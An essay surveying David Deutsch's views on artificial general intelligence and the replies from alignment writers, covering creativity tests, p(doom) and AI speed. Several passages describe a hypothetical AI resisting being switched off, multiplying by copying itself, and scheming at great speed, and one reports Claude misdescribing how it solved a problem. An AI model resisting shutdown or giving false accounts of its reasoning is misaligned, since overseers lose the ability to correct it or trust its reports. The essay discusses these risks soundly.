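# David Deutsch on AI: criticisms from AI safety writers and the replies

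## What Deutsch claims about AI and what his critics believe

David Deutsch is a British physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of quantum computing. His writing on knowledge and progress, especially *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), has led him to an unusual position on artificial intelligence. He expects people to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) one day, which he defines as a program that can create new explanations. He argues that such a program would be a person with a person's rights, and that humans could understand anything it could. He thinks fears that AI will wipe out humanity rest on bad philosophy.

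Several writers concerned with alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend or value, have answered Deutsch, mostly in interviews, blog posts and comment threads. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and wrote a rebuttal of his views on AI. Individuals have posted on both sides at LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, and at the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Brett Hall, also a podcaster, explains Deutsch's philosophy and uses it to argue against forecasts of AI catastrophe. Richard, who writes the Deep Dish blog, gave up his belief in AI doom and then conceded some points to readers who objected. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the Increments podcast, both doubt the doom scenario but disagree about how much speed of thought matters.

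### Deutsch's argument in five steps

Deutsch makes the argument outlined below across his 2011 book, the essay "Creative Blocks" (his own abridgement is available from the Oxford Martin School, 2012), and *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019).

1. Human brains are universal computers.
2. A mind that can create explanations can in principle explain everything that has an explanation.
3. This ability is all-or-nothing.
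4. An AGI would have the ability, and would therefore be a person.
5. Today's AI lacks it.

The first step in Deutsch's argument is computational universality, the ability of one machine, given enough time and memory, to run any program that any other computer can run. He holds that the laws of physics allow such a machine to emulate the behavior of any physical object as precisely as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects, so some program must do what a brain does, and AGI must be possible. The same principle also limits what an AGI can do. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that no AGI could exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a general-purpose computer. Brains can therefore think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which he expects technology to even out.

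The second step moves from running programs to understanding things. Deutsch calls a being that can in principle understand anything understandable a universal explainer. In *The Spark*, the third chapter of his book, he argues that only universal laws limit what people can do with explanations, whereas local circumstances limit every other adaptation in the biosphere. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview with Hall and the investor Naval Ravikant, he links this to the first step by saying that whatever a supposed superintelligence was doing, one could translate it down to the level of a Turing machine and back up into explanations.

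The weakest part of Deutsch's argument is the step from being able to run any program to being able to understand any explanation. Someone with a pencil and endless patience could carry out every operation of a program without knowing what the program was for. Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that a human mind with enough time and memory could understand any explanation. Richard, in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, defends this premise by suggesting that denying it is like supposing that a god has put arbitrary limits on what people can comprehend. This shifts the burden of proof to those who deny the premise, but it does not prove the premise.

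Deutsch bases the third step partly on definition, since he would not count a program as an AGI if it were missing any one of the cognitive abilities characteristic of people. He also appeals to biology. Apes copy useful behaviour without understanding its purpose, whereas humans understand it, so he argues that the information responsible for this difference must lie in the few stretches of DNA that separate humans from chimpanzees. He concludes that a single idea may be all that is missing. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong thread about the essay, objects that intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees already have three. The fourth could be tiny and still be useless to an engineer who did not know how to build the others. This objection weakens the case for a short route to AGI but not the all-or-nothing claim, since a mind that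 needs all four components also has a threshold.

The fourth step follows from Deutsch's definition of people as entities that can create explanatory knowledge, whether they are made of carbon or silicon. He writes in the 2011 book that there "can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such", only automation that lets the existing kind of thinking go faster and with more working memory. In the comments to *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) replies that Deutsch has let his abstractions distract him from ordinary inequalities of power.

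Deutsch thinks progress in present-day AI has run in the wrong direction. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's design of 1948 came from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal, whereas an AGI could decide in mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or give up chess and invent something else. He wrote this before the spread of large language models (LLMs), which developers train first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. He now uses one, ChatGPT, many times a day, but he told Naval that it understands nothing. He added that he would be wrong if such systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved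 it in November 2026.

### Conjecture and criticism

The fifth step relies on a theory of knowledge that Deutsch takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In this theory, people notice a problem, guess at an explanation, look for faults in the guess, and replace it with a better one. Observation helps weed out bad guesses but never supplies the guess itself. Deutsch (2011), in *The Reach of Explanations*, begins with the night sky, where the naked eye sees a few thousand glowing dots. Astronomers say the dots are spheres of hot gas millions of kilometres across, which nobody could have learned from their appearance alone. Everyday learning also requires guessing. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the adult is trying to do before the separate movements make sense.

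Deutsch therefore thinks that Bayesian updating, raising or lowering one's confidence in a hypothesis as evidence comes in, cannot amount to thinking. It adjusts or chooses among hypotheses that someone has already thought of. "Creative Blocks" gives two illustrations, and the LessWrong thread discusses both.

One of Deutsch's examples is the calendar. On thousands of consecutive days he saw that the year began with "19". When it first began with "20", he was not surprised, because he understood how people number years. Simple extrapolation would have predicted another "19". Commenters in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* reply that this defeats only a naive method working on a very small data set. One says that Solomonoff induction would have coped with the dates. This formal scheme weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit with the data. No computer can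 run it in full, though the commenter notes that people have built time-limited versions. A reader more sympathetic to Deutsch answers that the size of the data set doesn't matter, because checking the calendar every second would not have helped, and any statistical method fails once its assumptions break.

The other example is a program to explain dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect. To specify the program in the usual way, a client would have to list the acceptable outputs, and so would already have the explanations. Nobody can therefore specify a creative program the way they would specify one that converts temperatures. A commenter objects that a program could generate hypotheses at random and test them against the data, so the only remaining problem is efficiency. Another replies that this is like describing a Go program that examines every possible sequence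 of moves, because the description includes the workable methods but doesn't help anyone find them.

The critics seem to be right about the calendar example, since no serious statistical method works on a bare list of years. The physicist Howard Barnum goes further in his *Physics Today* review of *The Beginning of Infinity*: if Deutsch means that evidence cannot make a scientific law more probable, Barnum finds the view "deeply problematic". The dark matter example is harder to dismiss. Even there, a client need not know the answer in advance if there is a test for a good one. Such tests exist in mathematics, where software can check a proof that nobody has seen before. Deutsch would reply that explanations in general have no such test. Popper held that there is no criterion of truth, and Deutsch adds that a thinker revises its objectives as it thinks. Much of the disagreement is therefore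 about how much knowledge can be checked.

### The case for worry

Safety writers' argument starts with an AI's goals and does not require its thoughts to be beyond human understanding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The stock example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Being able to explain its reasons would not give this machine better ones. Ali Afroz, a reader quoted by Deep Dish, points out that it could explain perfectly well that it acts as it does because that produces paperclips.

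The thesis is about whether a strange goal is possible, not how likely it is. To judge the likelihood, safety writers look at how developers make AI. The notes to Greenberg's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with the safety researcher Nate Soares, raise the worry that developers grow these systems rather than craft them, and that training may produce drives nobody chose.

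Instrumental convergence, also Bostrom's term, is the claim that very different goals give an agent similar reasons to survive and gain resources. Even if the paperclip machine places no value on its own existence, it will make more paperclips if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Richard doesn't dispute this reasoning, but he doubts that LLMs will become agents to which it applies. Afroz answers that a system that merely behaves as if it had goals would be dangerous enough.

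On this account, speed and number turn an unwelcome goal into a catastrophe. Jacob, another of Richard's readers, compares an AGI with a serial killer, who thinks at human speed and whom the police can lock up. A program with the same values might think far faster. It could also multiply because, as Deutsch himself observes, anyone can copy a program onto many computers at the touch of a button. None of this contradicts Deutsch's first two steps.

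Deutsch disputes orthogonality, the idea that what a system wants is separate from how well it computes. The person who pressed him hardest on this in public was the psychologist Steven Pinker, who himself calls the paperclip story preposterous. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Pinker followed David Hume in defending orthogonality, and argued that a powerful machine would have no reason to mind being a slave unless someone had given it a wish for freedom. Deutsch replied that he would not call such a machine general, because a creative system cannot also be an obedient one. He argued that if engineers in 1900 had built a machine to find new sources of electricity, but made it incapable of thinking about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power. Nobody can know beforehand which ideas a problem will require, so any limit on what a mind can think about will eventually rule out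 a solution.

Pinker granted that such a machine would need unlimited access to knowledge but asked why it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch answered that a creative system must choose between lines of research, such as steam or solar power, and so must have values that it can change. The uranium example is a good argument against forbidding topics. It gives weaker support to Deutsch's claim about goals, since a machine can switch from steam to solar power and keep the goal of generating electricity.

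### Prophecy and risk

Some people who worry about AI state a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause human extinction. Deutsch regards such figures as prophecy. Again following Popper, he argues that the future depends partly on what people will discover, and that nobody can predict the content of a discovery without having already made it. *The Beginning of Infinity* distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can yet know. Astronomers can predict an eclipse, but there is no comparable theory of what AI will do after inventions that nobody has made yet.

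When Walker raised p(doom), Deutsch said that it describes the contents of somebody's brain, while the real probability is "unknowable". He also described a trap for anyone who gives a number. Answering zero or one breaks the Bayesian rules, because no evidence could then change that person's mind. But anyone who gives another number, even one in a million, will hear that the end of civilisation is infinitely bad and that any sacrifice is justified to prevent it.

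Pinker conceded that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" people may be picking numbers at random. Elsewhere he defended putting numbers on beliefs. People bet on single events such as elections, and their winnings over many bets show how well their confidence matches the world. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, in which forecasters who used numbers and kept adjusting them did better than pundits with big ideas. Deutsch answered that betting markets reward knowledge. He once bought Apple shares when others expected the company to fail, because he thought he knew something they did not.

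Tetlock's results do not show that anyone's p(doom) is accurate, since there is no series of past human extinctions to check it against. But the critics' answer does not require precise numbers. A government deciding whether to restrict a technology has to weigh the risks of each option under uncertainty, including the risks of doing nothing. Deutsch weighs such risks too. In the same conversation, he allowed that there might, in some circumstances, be a case for a moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also guessed that AGI is a very long way off. That is a forecast about future knowledge, and it is hard to reconcile with his remark that only one idea may be missing. If discoveries cannot be foreseen, nobody can be sure that this idea will take a long time to find.

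Deutsch is right that infinite stakes make the calculation useless. The solution is to give the loss a finite weight and count the downsides of precautions, which people who fear AI can do as well as anyone. *Varieties of Doom* rejects the idea that a probability of doom above 10 per cent settles what to do. Its writer sometimes gave a figure of 12 per cent in private conversation, but found the term "doom" nebulous.

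Throughout the rest of the exchange, Deutsch and his critics disagree on three questions. The first is whether anyone can tell if a machine is creative in his sense, and so whether LLMs already are. The second is whether faster and more numerous AIs would outmatch humans who can understand everything the AIs can. The third is whether being a person would make an AI safe.

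## Can anyone tell whether a machine is creative in Deutsch's sense?

Deutsch's critics accuse him of vagueness because he doesn't specify what a program would have to do to count as creative, and he denies that any behavioural test could settle the question. Yet he is confident that LLMs are not creative. These positions are awkward to hold together, because someone who can't say how to detect creativity needs some other way of knowing that LLMs lack it. Either position would be easy to defend alone, since many useful concepts have no exact definition.

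### Search and remixing

The complaint about the missing specification recurs in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, the LessWrong thread on "Creative Blocks". One commenter thinks Deutsch makes creativity seem mysterious when it "is just search", made more efficient by experience with similar problems. The commenter's example is chess, where beginners consider many moves, most of them terrible, and grandmasters rely more on memory. Another commenter, Vaniver, replies that this is correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. A third compares it to defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms.

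Vaniver admits in reply that nobody yet knew how to search through explanations efficiently, which helps Deutsch. But it also makes Deutsch's view of LLMs harder to defend, because if creativity is a kind of search that nobody can describe, there is little basis for saying that a trained network isn't doing it.

Deutsch refuses to define creativity because, according to an automatic summary of one of his interviews on Summify, he thinks any formal definition of creativity, knowledge or explanation risks confining it within a system. This fits his Popperian view that there is no criterion of truth. The summary also describes human creativity as making bold, narrow leaps through an immense space of possibilities, and AI as rearranging existing information. But an observer sees only the result of the search, so this contrast is little help in telling whether a machine is creative.

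Disagreeable Me, a reader quoted by Deep Dish, describes how an LLM might do something very like conjecture and criticism. The user raises the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, so that the model produces many ideas. The user then lowers it, asks the model which ideas are worth pursuing, has it vary those, and repeats the process. Richard agrees that this works for some problems, but thinks a person with taste has to choose among the results when they are hard to verify. He has also come to hate Deutsch's use of the word "creativity". He finds it "increasingly absurd and embarrassing" to deny that AI is creative in the everyday sense, when it writes better poems than almost anyone. He still agrees with Deutsch that this work is pastiche, since an AI can produce convincing Bach only because Bach wrote so much first.

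Amaro Koberle, who defends Deutsch on the EA Forum, puts the claim more strongly. He writes that LLMs "remix what exists in their training corpus" and originate no explanatory theories. One critic calls this a very confident statement with "zero supporting evidence" and would bet against the prediction that LLMs will never originate such a theory. Another commenter asks whether the timescale is one year or a thousand, and what new science would be needed. This commenter considers Koberle's claim true as stated, because no LLM had produced an explanatory theory by then.

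The two commenters are discussing different claims. One is that LLMs have not done something, which a single case could overturn, and the other is that they cannot do it, which needs an argument about how they work. Koberle argues that Darwin did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks, and that if exposure to data could produce creativity, there would already be a method for producing Einsteins. But Deutsch counts ordinary people as universal explainers too, so the lack of such a method doesn't show who or what has the ability. Koberle later told a commenter that he offers his arguments as conjectures and would never call them settled truth. His critic would probably accept that, though the post itself reads as much more certain.

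### The cat and the door handle

In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, Patel described a cat that wants to get through a closed door, so it climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle. It has never seen another cat do this, or a human open a door that way. Patel saw this as a conjecture, that turning the handle will open the door, followed by a test. He asked Deutsch whether the cat must therefore have at least a bounded form of creativity. Deutsch can hardly say yes, because he holds that creativity is all-or-nothing. If cats had a little of it, humans might just have more, and some other mind more still.

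Deutsch answered that the cat has inherited a very sophisticated program for coping with surroundings it has never met. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest faces a pattern of trees that no wolf has faced before, and still finds a way round each one. Its genes supply instructions for generating suitable behaviour from what it senses. Deutsch said that robotics was nowhere near matching this, but that the chase takes no creativity, because the "same program will lead the next wolf to do the same thing". He contrasted the wolf with people round a campfire telling a scary story about a wolf that almost ate them. Storytelling needs much less sophisticated programming than the chase, but Deutsch considers it a typical creative activity, of the same kind as forming an explanation.

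Patel had trouble imagining how a cat's ancestors could have acquired the genetic knowledge that jumping on a metal rod opens a wooden plank. Deutsch suggested that such knowledge could have evolved in undergrowth, where an animal without elaborate programs would get stuck and starve. He also said that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making matters worse for a moment to get free. But he allowed that an animal's programming could easily include this trick if its environment had often required it.

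The remark about the next wolf suggests an experiment that might separate the two readings. A researcher could put many cats that have never seen a door handle in front of the same door. If the cats have inherited the solution, most of them should reach it by similar steps, whereas if each cat is guessing, their attempts should vary. However, an inherited program that included some random trial and error would also produce variety. Uniform behaviour wouldn't prove a lack of creativity either, because on Deutsch's own account a human mind is a program, so two exact copies of a person in the same circumstances would also do the same thing. Repetition among wolves is at best a clue to where the knowledge came from, since knowledge shared by the whole species is probably in the genes.

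A better experiment would use a latch that opens only after the animal has pushed the door more tightly shut, which is the kind of move Deutsch says dogs cannot conceive of. His reading predicts that cats will fail unless their ancestors often met something similar. But if a cat succeeded, he could always suggest another ancestral habitat to explain it. The experiment tests his reading only if he says beforehand what the inherited program cannot do. In 2022 he named storytelling as one such thing, and LLMs now tell campfire stories on request. He can reply that they learned from a vast number of human stories. In both cases, he needs to show that the knowledge existed before the animal or machine used it.

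### Similar outputs, different processes

Critics who charge Deutsch with vagueness want a behaviour to watch for, but he thinks only an explanation of how creativity works could tell anyone how to build or recognise it. In "Creative Blocks" he argues that no amount of improvement at the tasks programs already perform will produce creativity. He gives the example of self-awareness, saying that programmers could easily make a computer pass the mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to learn facts about itself, without bringing it any closer to being a person.

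He takes the same view of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He discussed why it "is not a test" with Lulie Tanett in *AGI (with David Deutsch)* in April 2023. The essay *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* reports his general position that no behavioural test of AGI exists. "Creative Blocks" adds that engineers could not evolve an AGI by automatically selecting the programs that do best on the Turing test, because the judges would need the ability that the programs lack. In *David Deutsch*, a *Spectator* interview, he told Colwell (2025) that LLMs can certainly appear human-like, but so can pets to the people who anthropomorphise them.

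Deutsch is right that two systems can produce similar outputs in different ways, as a loudspeaker and a violin do. But systems that work differently can still have the same abilities, and he defines creativity by what it produces. Pointing out that an LLM works by predicting text is therefore not enough to show that it isn't creative. He would also have to say why a system that works this way could not arrive at a new explanation.

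A commenter in the LessWrong thread points out a counterexample to Deutsch's claim that people must understand creativity before they can program it. Evolution produced human creativity without understanding anything. The EA Forum critic adds that nobody knows how humans create language or prove mathematical conjectures, yet developers have built AIs that do both. On Reddit, thomas_mk, whom Deep Dish quotes, expects reinforcement learning to produce creativity as evolution did, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward and creativity helps earn rewards.

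Chugg warns against inferring from the universal approximation theorem that a neural network could do whatever a brain does. The theorem guarantees only that, for any given function, there exists a network that approximates it as closely as anyone likes. That network may have to be exponentially large, and the theorem doesn't show that the networks companies are actually training can do this. Chugg's objection defeats this theoretical argument, but it doesn't support Deutsch's claim that people must understand creativity before they can program it. People have to look at the results to find out whether present training methods can produce creativity.

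Patel's interview contains a more usable criterion. Patel asked about a program that trains on financial history and makes its owner a trillion dollars. Deutsch credited the owner, whose idea of how to search for trades made the fortune, just as he would credit the inventor of the paperclip for paperclips. Patel objected that AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess, began as an almost blank network. Deutsch thought a machine might work things out for itself in chess, "but not in the economy", where most value comes from ideas like the smartphone. No AI short of an AGI could have had that idea, he said. The criterion is therefore whether the programmers, or the people who wrote the training data, already had the knowledge in the output. Koberle made the same distinction when a reader noticed that an LLM had helped write his post. He replied that the ideas and reasoning were his and that the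 model had only helped with composition.

Richard suggests controlling for this by training an AI only on material up to the sixteenth century. If Deutsch is right, he says, it would never come up with major-minor tonality or the complexity of a fugue. He adds that this is what we see, but he cites no such experiment. A failure would be hard to interpret, since little material survives from before 1600 and almost nobody alive at the time invented the fugue either. A success would be much more informative, because the AI could not have copied the idea from later composers.

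### The quantum gravity test

Deutsch has publicly accepted one piece of evidence that would change his mind. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, visited the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin. Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* recounts that Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by putting Deutsch on a live link from Oxford.

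Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also tell the story of how it did this, what problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on this one, although it "still just looked like a language model output", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him. Asked whether that would make it an AGI, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

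The story was essential to Deutsch's answer. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He says human thinking mainly consists of choosing motivations, whereas turning a prompt into an output is mechanical.

This seems to contradict his view that no behavioural test exists, since a theory and a story about it are both outputs. He can avoid the contradiction by treating them as scientific evidence: creativity would be the best available explanation of what GPT-8 had done, even though nobody had a checklist for creativity in general. But although success would convince him, failure would mean very little, because no human has solved quantum gravity either. The test therefore cannot be the source of his confidence that present LLMs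 lack creativity.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. This isn't a problem for Deutsch, because by generality he means the capacity to understand anything, not knowledge of everything. A bigger difficulty is that the model could give a false account of how it solved quantum gravity. Jacob, one of Richard's readers, describes a case in which Claude got the right answer to an arithmetic problem by a strange method and then described the one taught in schools. But people also misremember how they came up with their ideas, and we don't usually conclude that they had none.

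### Whether a proof is an explanation

In 2026 AI models found answers to two long-standing open problems. One concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, such as the length of cable needed to join a group of towns. For decades computer scientists had wanted a method of finding it that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on 23 November. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

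The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to a point of the same space. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discusses a map, found with Anthropic's model Fable, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

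Both results pass the test of origin that Deutsch applied to the trading program. Nobody had the answers beforehand, including the programmers and the people who wrote the training data. The results may combine known techniques, and one could call them remixes for that reason, but most theorems by human mathematicians also combine known techniques. Given Tao's remark about brute force, Fable is also unlikely to have succeeded by random guessing.

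It is less obvious that both results are explanations. The counterexample proves that the conjecture is false, but a reader can check every line of the calculation without learning why such a map exists. Deutsch usually identifies a good explanation by whether it is hard to vary, meaning that its details cannot change without spoiling it. The counterexample is also hard to vary, since a random change to one of its coefficients would almost certainly ruin it. So being hard to vary isn't enough to make something explanatory.

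The spanning tree algorithm has a better claim. Proving that it works requires an argument that covers every possible network, and the ideas in that argument explain why such a fast method is possible. In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch includes abstractions, among them the infinite and the infinitesimal, in the world that people think about, so he could hardly object that the argument is only mathematics.

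Tom Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) gives Deutsch's side a way to accept the results and still doubt that machines are creative in his sense. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. He argues that generative AI has mastered induction, or finding statistical patterns, and is quickly mastering deduction, in the form of formal proof, but lacks abduction, the generation of new explanatory hypotheses. His test case is general relativity, which Einstein reached with little observational data.

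This distinction is useful for physics, where a new theory may need concepts that nobody has written down. It fits mathematics less well. Checking a proof is deduction, but the rules of deduction do not identify which of the endless valid steps lead to a solution. Somebody has to guess which idea will work and drop it if it fails, which is how Deutsch describes thinking. The main ideas behind the spanning tree algorithm look like such guesses.

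Deutsch could point instead to the choice of problem. All these problems were famous, and people had already decided they were worth solving. A model that works on a problem because someone set it would not meet the part of Altman's condition about why the model chose its subject. Deutsch could insist on that part without changing his test, since he accepted it in 2025. But it tests motivation more than the ability to explain, and a doctoral student who solves a problem set by a supervisor has still created something.

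The Riemann hypothesis is harder for Deutsch to set aside, because he told Naval that he would be wrong if LLMs proved it, and Alpöge has now proved it with Claude, as Williams reported. Deutsch could still argue that Alpöge supplied the decisive ideas, which a record of the work could settle. If the ideas came from Claude, Deutsch would be changing his test if he now said that a proof was never the right kind of achievement.

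Deutsch still had his doubts in the summer. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists him as the speaker for a discussion on 30 July 2026 entitled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". The discussion came before the spanning tree paper and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, both from November.

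## Would faster and more numerous AIs outmatch humans who can understand the same things?

If a future AI met Deutsch's standard for creativity, he would call it an AGI and say that humans could understand anything it understood. That doesn't settle who would win if the two competed. Häggström remarks that if universality protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he disputes Deutsch's statement that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". He grants Deutsch's theory for the sake of argument, but writes that people still have plenty of shortcomings here and now, and that machines with overwhelming military power would be unequal to them in at least one important sense.

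An anonymous commenter on Häggström's blog correctly points out that Deutsch never argued that robots could not wipe out humanity, and that Häggström's quotation omits important sentences. In those sentences, Deutsch expects technology to let people think faster and with more working memory, eventually through "add-ons for the brain". His argument needs this augmentation because, without it, humans and AGIs could reach the same explanations however unequal they were in power. If they also had equally good hardware, they would differ only in what they know.

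In a conversation transcribed in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris 2016), the writer Sam Harris asked Deutsch to imagine seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Alan Turing's work. Deutsch replied that humans had lived in something like this condition for almost all of their existence. People had the capacity for science, but their cultures kept them from using it. On Deutsch's own account, then, a Stone Age band and a modern army would be capable of understanding the same things, yet nobody would expect an even fight between them.

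### Can humans follow everything an AGI can?

Critics also argue that humans may lack the memory to understand everything an AI could. A universal Turing machine has unlimited memory and a brain doesn't, so a large enough shortage would put some ideas out of reach, however long a person spent on them. Deutsch partly agrees. He told Harris that a chicken certainly lacks the memory to learn quantum computation. But if aliens wanted to teach us something too big for a human brain, he said, we could enlarge our brains, since no law of physics forbids it.

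Until then people have notebooks and computers, and Deutsch likes to quote a remark attributed to Einstein, that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. But a notebook can hold an argument that nobody understands. A patient reader could check every line of a million-page proof and confirm the result, but would forget the early chapters long before the end. Like the person who runs a program with a pencil, this reader would not understand the whole. Understanding an idea usually involves connecting it to other things one knows and noticing where it would fail.

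A future implant might solve this by letting the reader hold the whole proof in mind. But that reader might be no more able to explain it to an unaugmented colleague than an adult is to explain calculus to a toddler. So even if Deutsch is right that no explanation is permanently beyond human understanding, people might still be unable to follow an AGI's reasoning when they need to check it.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) accuses Deutsch of confusing theoretical universality with actual cognitive performance. Every ordinary computer can in principle run the same programs, but nobody thinks all computers are equally capable. This objection doesn't refute universality itself, which allows for such differences. DYEL's *Universal explainers*, a short definition of Deutsch's term, grants that people differ in speed, memory and inclination. The objection does apply to anyone who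 infers equal intelligence from universality. According to the podcast episode *Universality and IQ*, Brett Hall draws that inference and argues that all humans have an equal capacity to learn.

### Patel's argument from differences among people

In his essay "Contra David Deutsch on AI", published on 17 January 2022, Patel criticises the idea of universal explainers because it "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". According to *Computational and Explanatory Universality*, the sequel to the episode about Hall, he prefers a hypothesis he calls "Hardware+Scaling" but admits that it has problems. In his interview with Deutsch, Patel used the cat at the door as his animal example. His human example was test results.

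Patel said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fall into the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey, which means they cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such a person could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage that limits them, but that a problem affecting 24 per cent of the population is "definitely not hardware". He said these people lack knowledge, and often a reason to get it. Hall, for instance, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Deutsch compared people who can't read a licence to members of another culture, who would have to learn much more than a language before quantum computing made sense to them.

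Deutsch gave no reason why a common limitation can't be a hardware one. Short-sightedness is common, and it is a fault in the eye.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins separated at birth correlate at about 0.8, roughly what one would get by testing the same person on two different days. Deutsch suggested that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. For example, IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and adults might be responding to something in the child's appearance, which identical twins share. Patel objected that parents in separate homes would have to respond reliably to a trait that researchers had failed to find. Deutsch replied that parents process a great deal of information about their children without knowing it.

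An unidentified trait that works through unidentified treatment could exist, but this explanation fails Deutsch's own test that a good explanation is hard to vary. He also said that the hardware theory explains nothing beyond the possibility that hardware is the cause. That criticism is fairer, because a correlation does not show how genes would produce the difference.

Even if Patel is right about the genes, his figures don't refute the claim that all people can understand the same things. They measure how people perform after an ordinary upbringing, which is weak evidence of what the slowest learner could grasp with unlimited time and help. They are stronger evidence against the idea that being able to understand the same things makes people equally capable in practice. If fairly small differences in speed and memory explain why one person can program at Apple and another can't total a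 deposit slip, the far larger differences between a brain and an AGI should matter a great deal. Deutsch therefore has a reason to insist that hardware hardly matters among healthy people.

### Can humans share the faster hardware?

Deutsch repeated his case for augmentation in September 2025 on *Strange Loop*, a podcast from the company Sana. Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, suggested that an AGI might do decades of thinking in seconds. Deutsch agreed that faster hardware would bring faster progress. But he said a very fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and "a human can have a fast computer", so there is no difference.

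Faster hardware would help an AGI more than it would help a human. If computers became a thousand times faster, all of the AGI's thinking would speed up because it runs on one, whereas a human would gain only on the tasks he or she could hand over. Deutsch said on the same podcast that LLMs have perhaps doubled his writing speed, which is a large gain for a writer but tiny compared with the one Hellermark was imagining.

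To match the AGI, people would need to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch argued to Patel that this is possible because any part of the brain affects the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the right signals and adjusted the right chemicals could therefore do the same job, or give someone an ability they were born without. Patel disputed that people could expand the brain's speed and memory "arbitrarily and easily". Deutsch's argument shows at most that such devices can exist. It doesn't show how hard they are to build, or whether they will be ready in time.

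Harris, too, worried about timing. He pictured AIs as intelligent as humans but a million times faster, so that a week of scheming would give them 20,000 years of thought. Deutsch answered that they would first have to reach a point when they had done only one year of thinking. At that point, he said, they would want to take humans along, and humans could adopt their better ideas and argue them out of the worse ones. At Harris's speed, however, a year of thought would take about 32 seconds. Deutsch replied that slower versions of the technology would come first, as brain add-ons that humans could use too.

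Harris then asked what would happen if superhuman AI turned out to be easier to build than the implants. Deutsch found this "a bit implausible" but gave no detailed reason. It is hard to be confident about this on his own view of prophecy, which applies equally to predicting which of two inventions will come first. An AGI might also gain speed just by moving to a better computer, whereas speeding up a human would require surgery and a good understanding of how neurons encode thoughts.

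Later in the conversation, Harris asked whether any deep principle prevents people from building the nightmare he had described, and Deutsch said no. Deutsch thinks it must be true that humans can in principle close any gap in understanding, but that a good outcome is only "available to us if we play our cards right".

### A thousand people, or a billion copies

Some of Deutsch's defenders estimate the advantage of speed. The commenter on Häggström's blog quotes a claim that an AGI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a human brain would be "very roughly as good as having 1000 people work on something". The claim comes from curi.us, the website of Elliot Temple, who draws on Popper and Deutsch to argue against AI alignment research. Temple appears to have written it. In another post, which the commenter attributes to him by name, Temple says that an AGI "won't dramatically outthink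 us".

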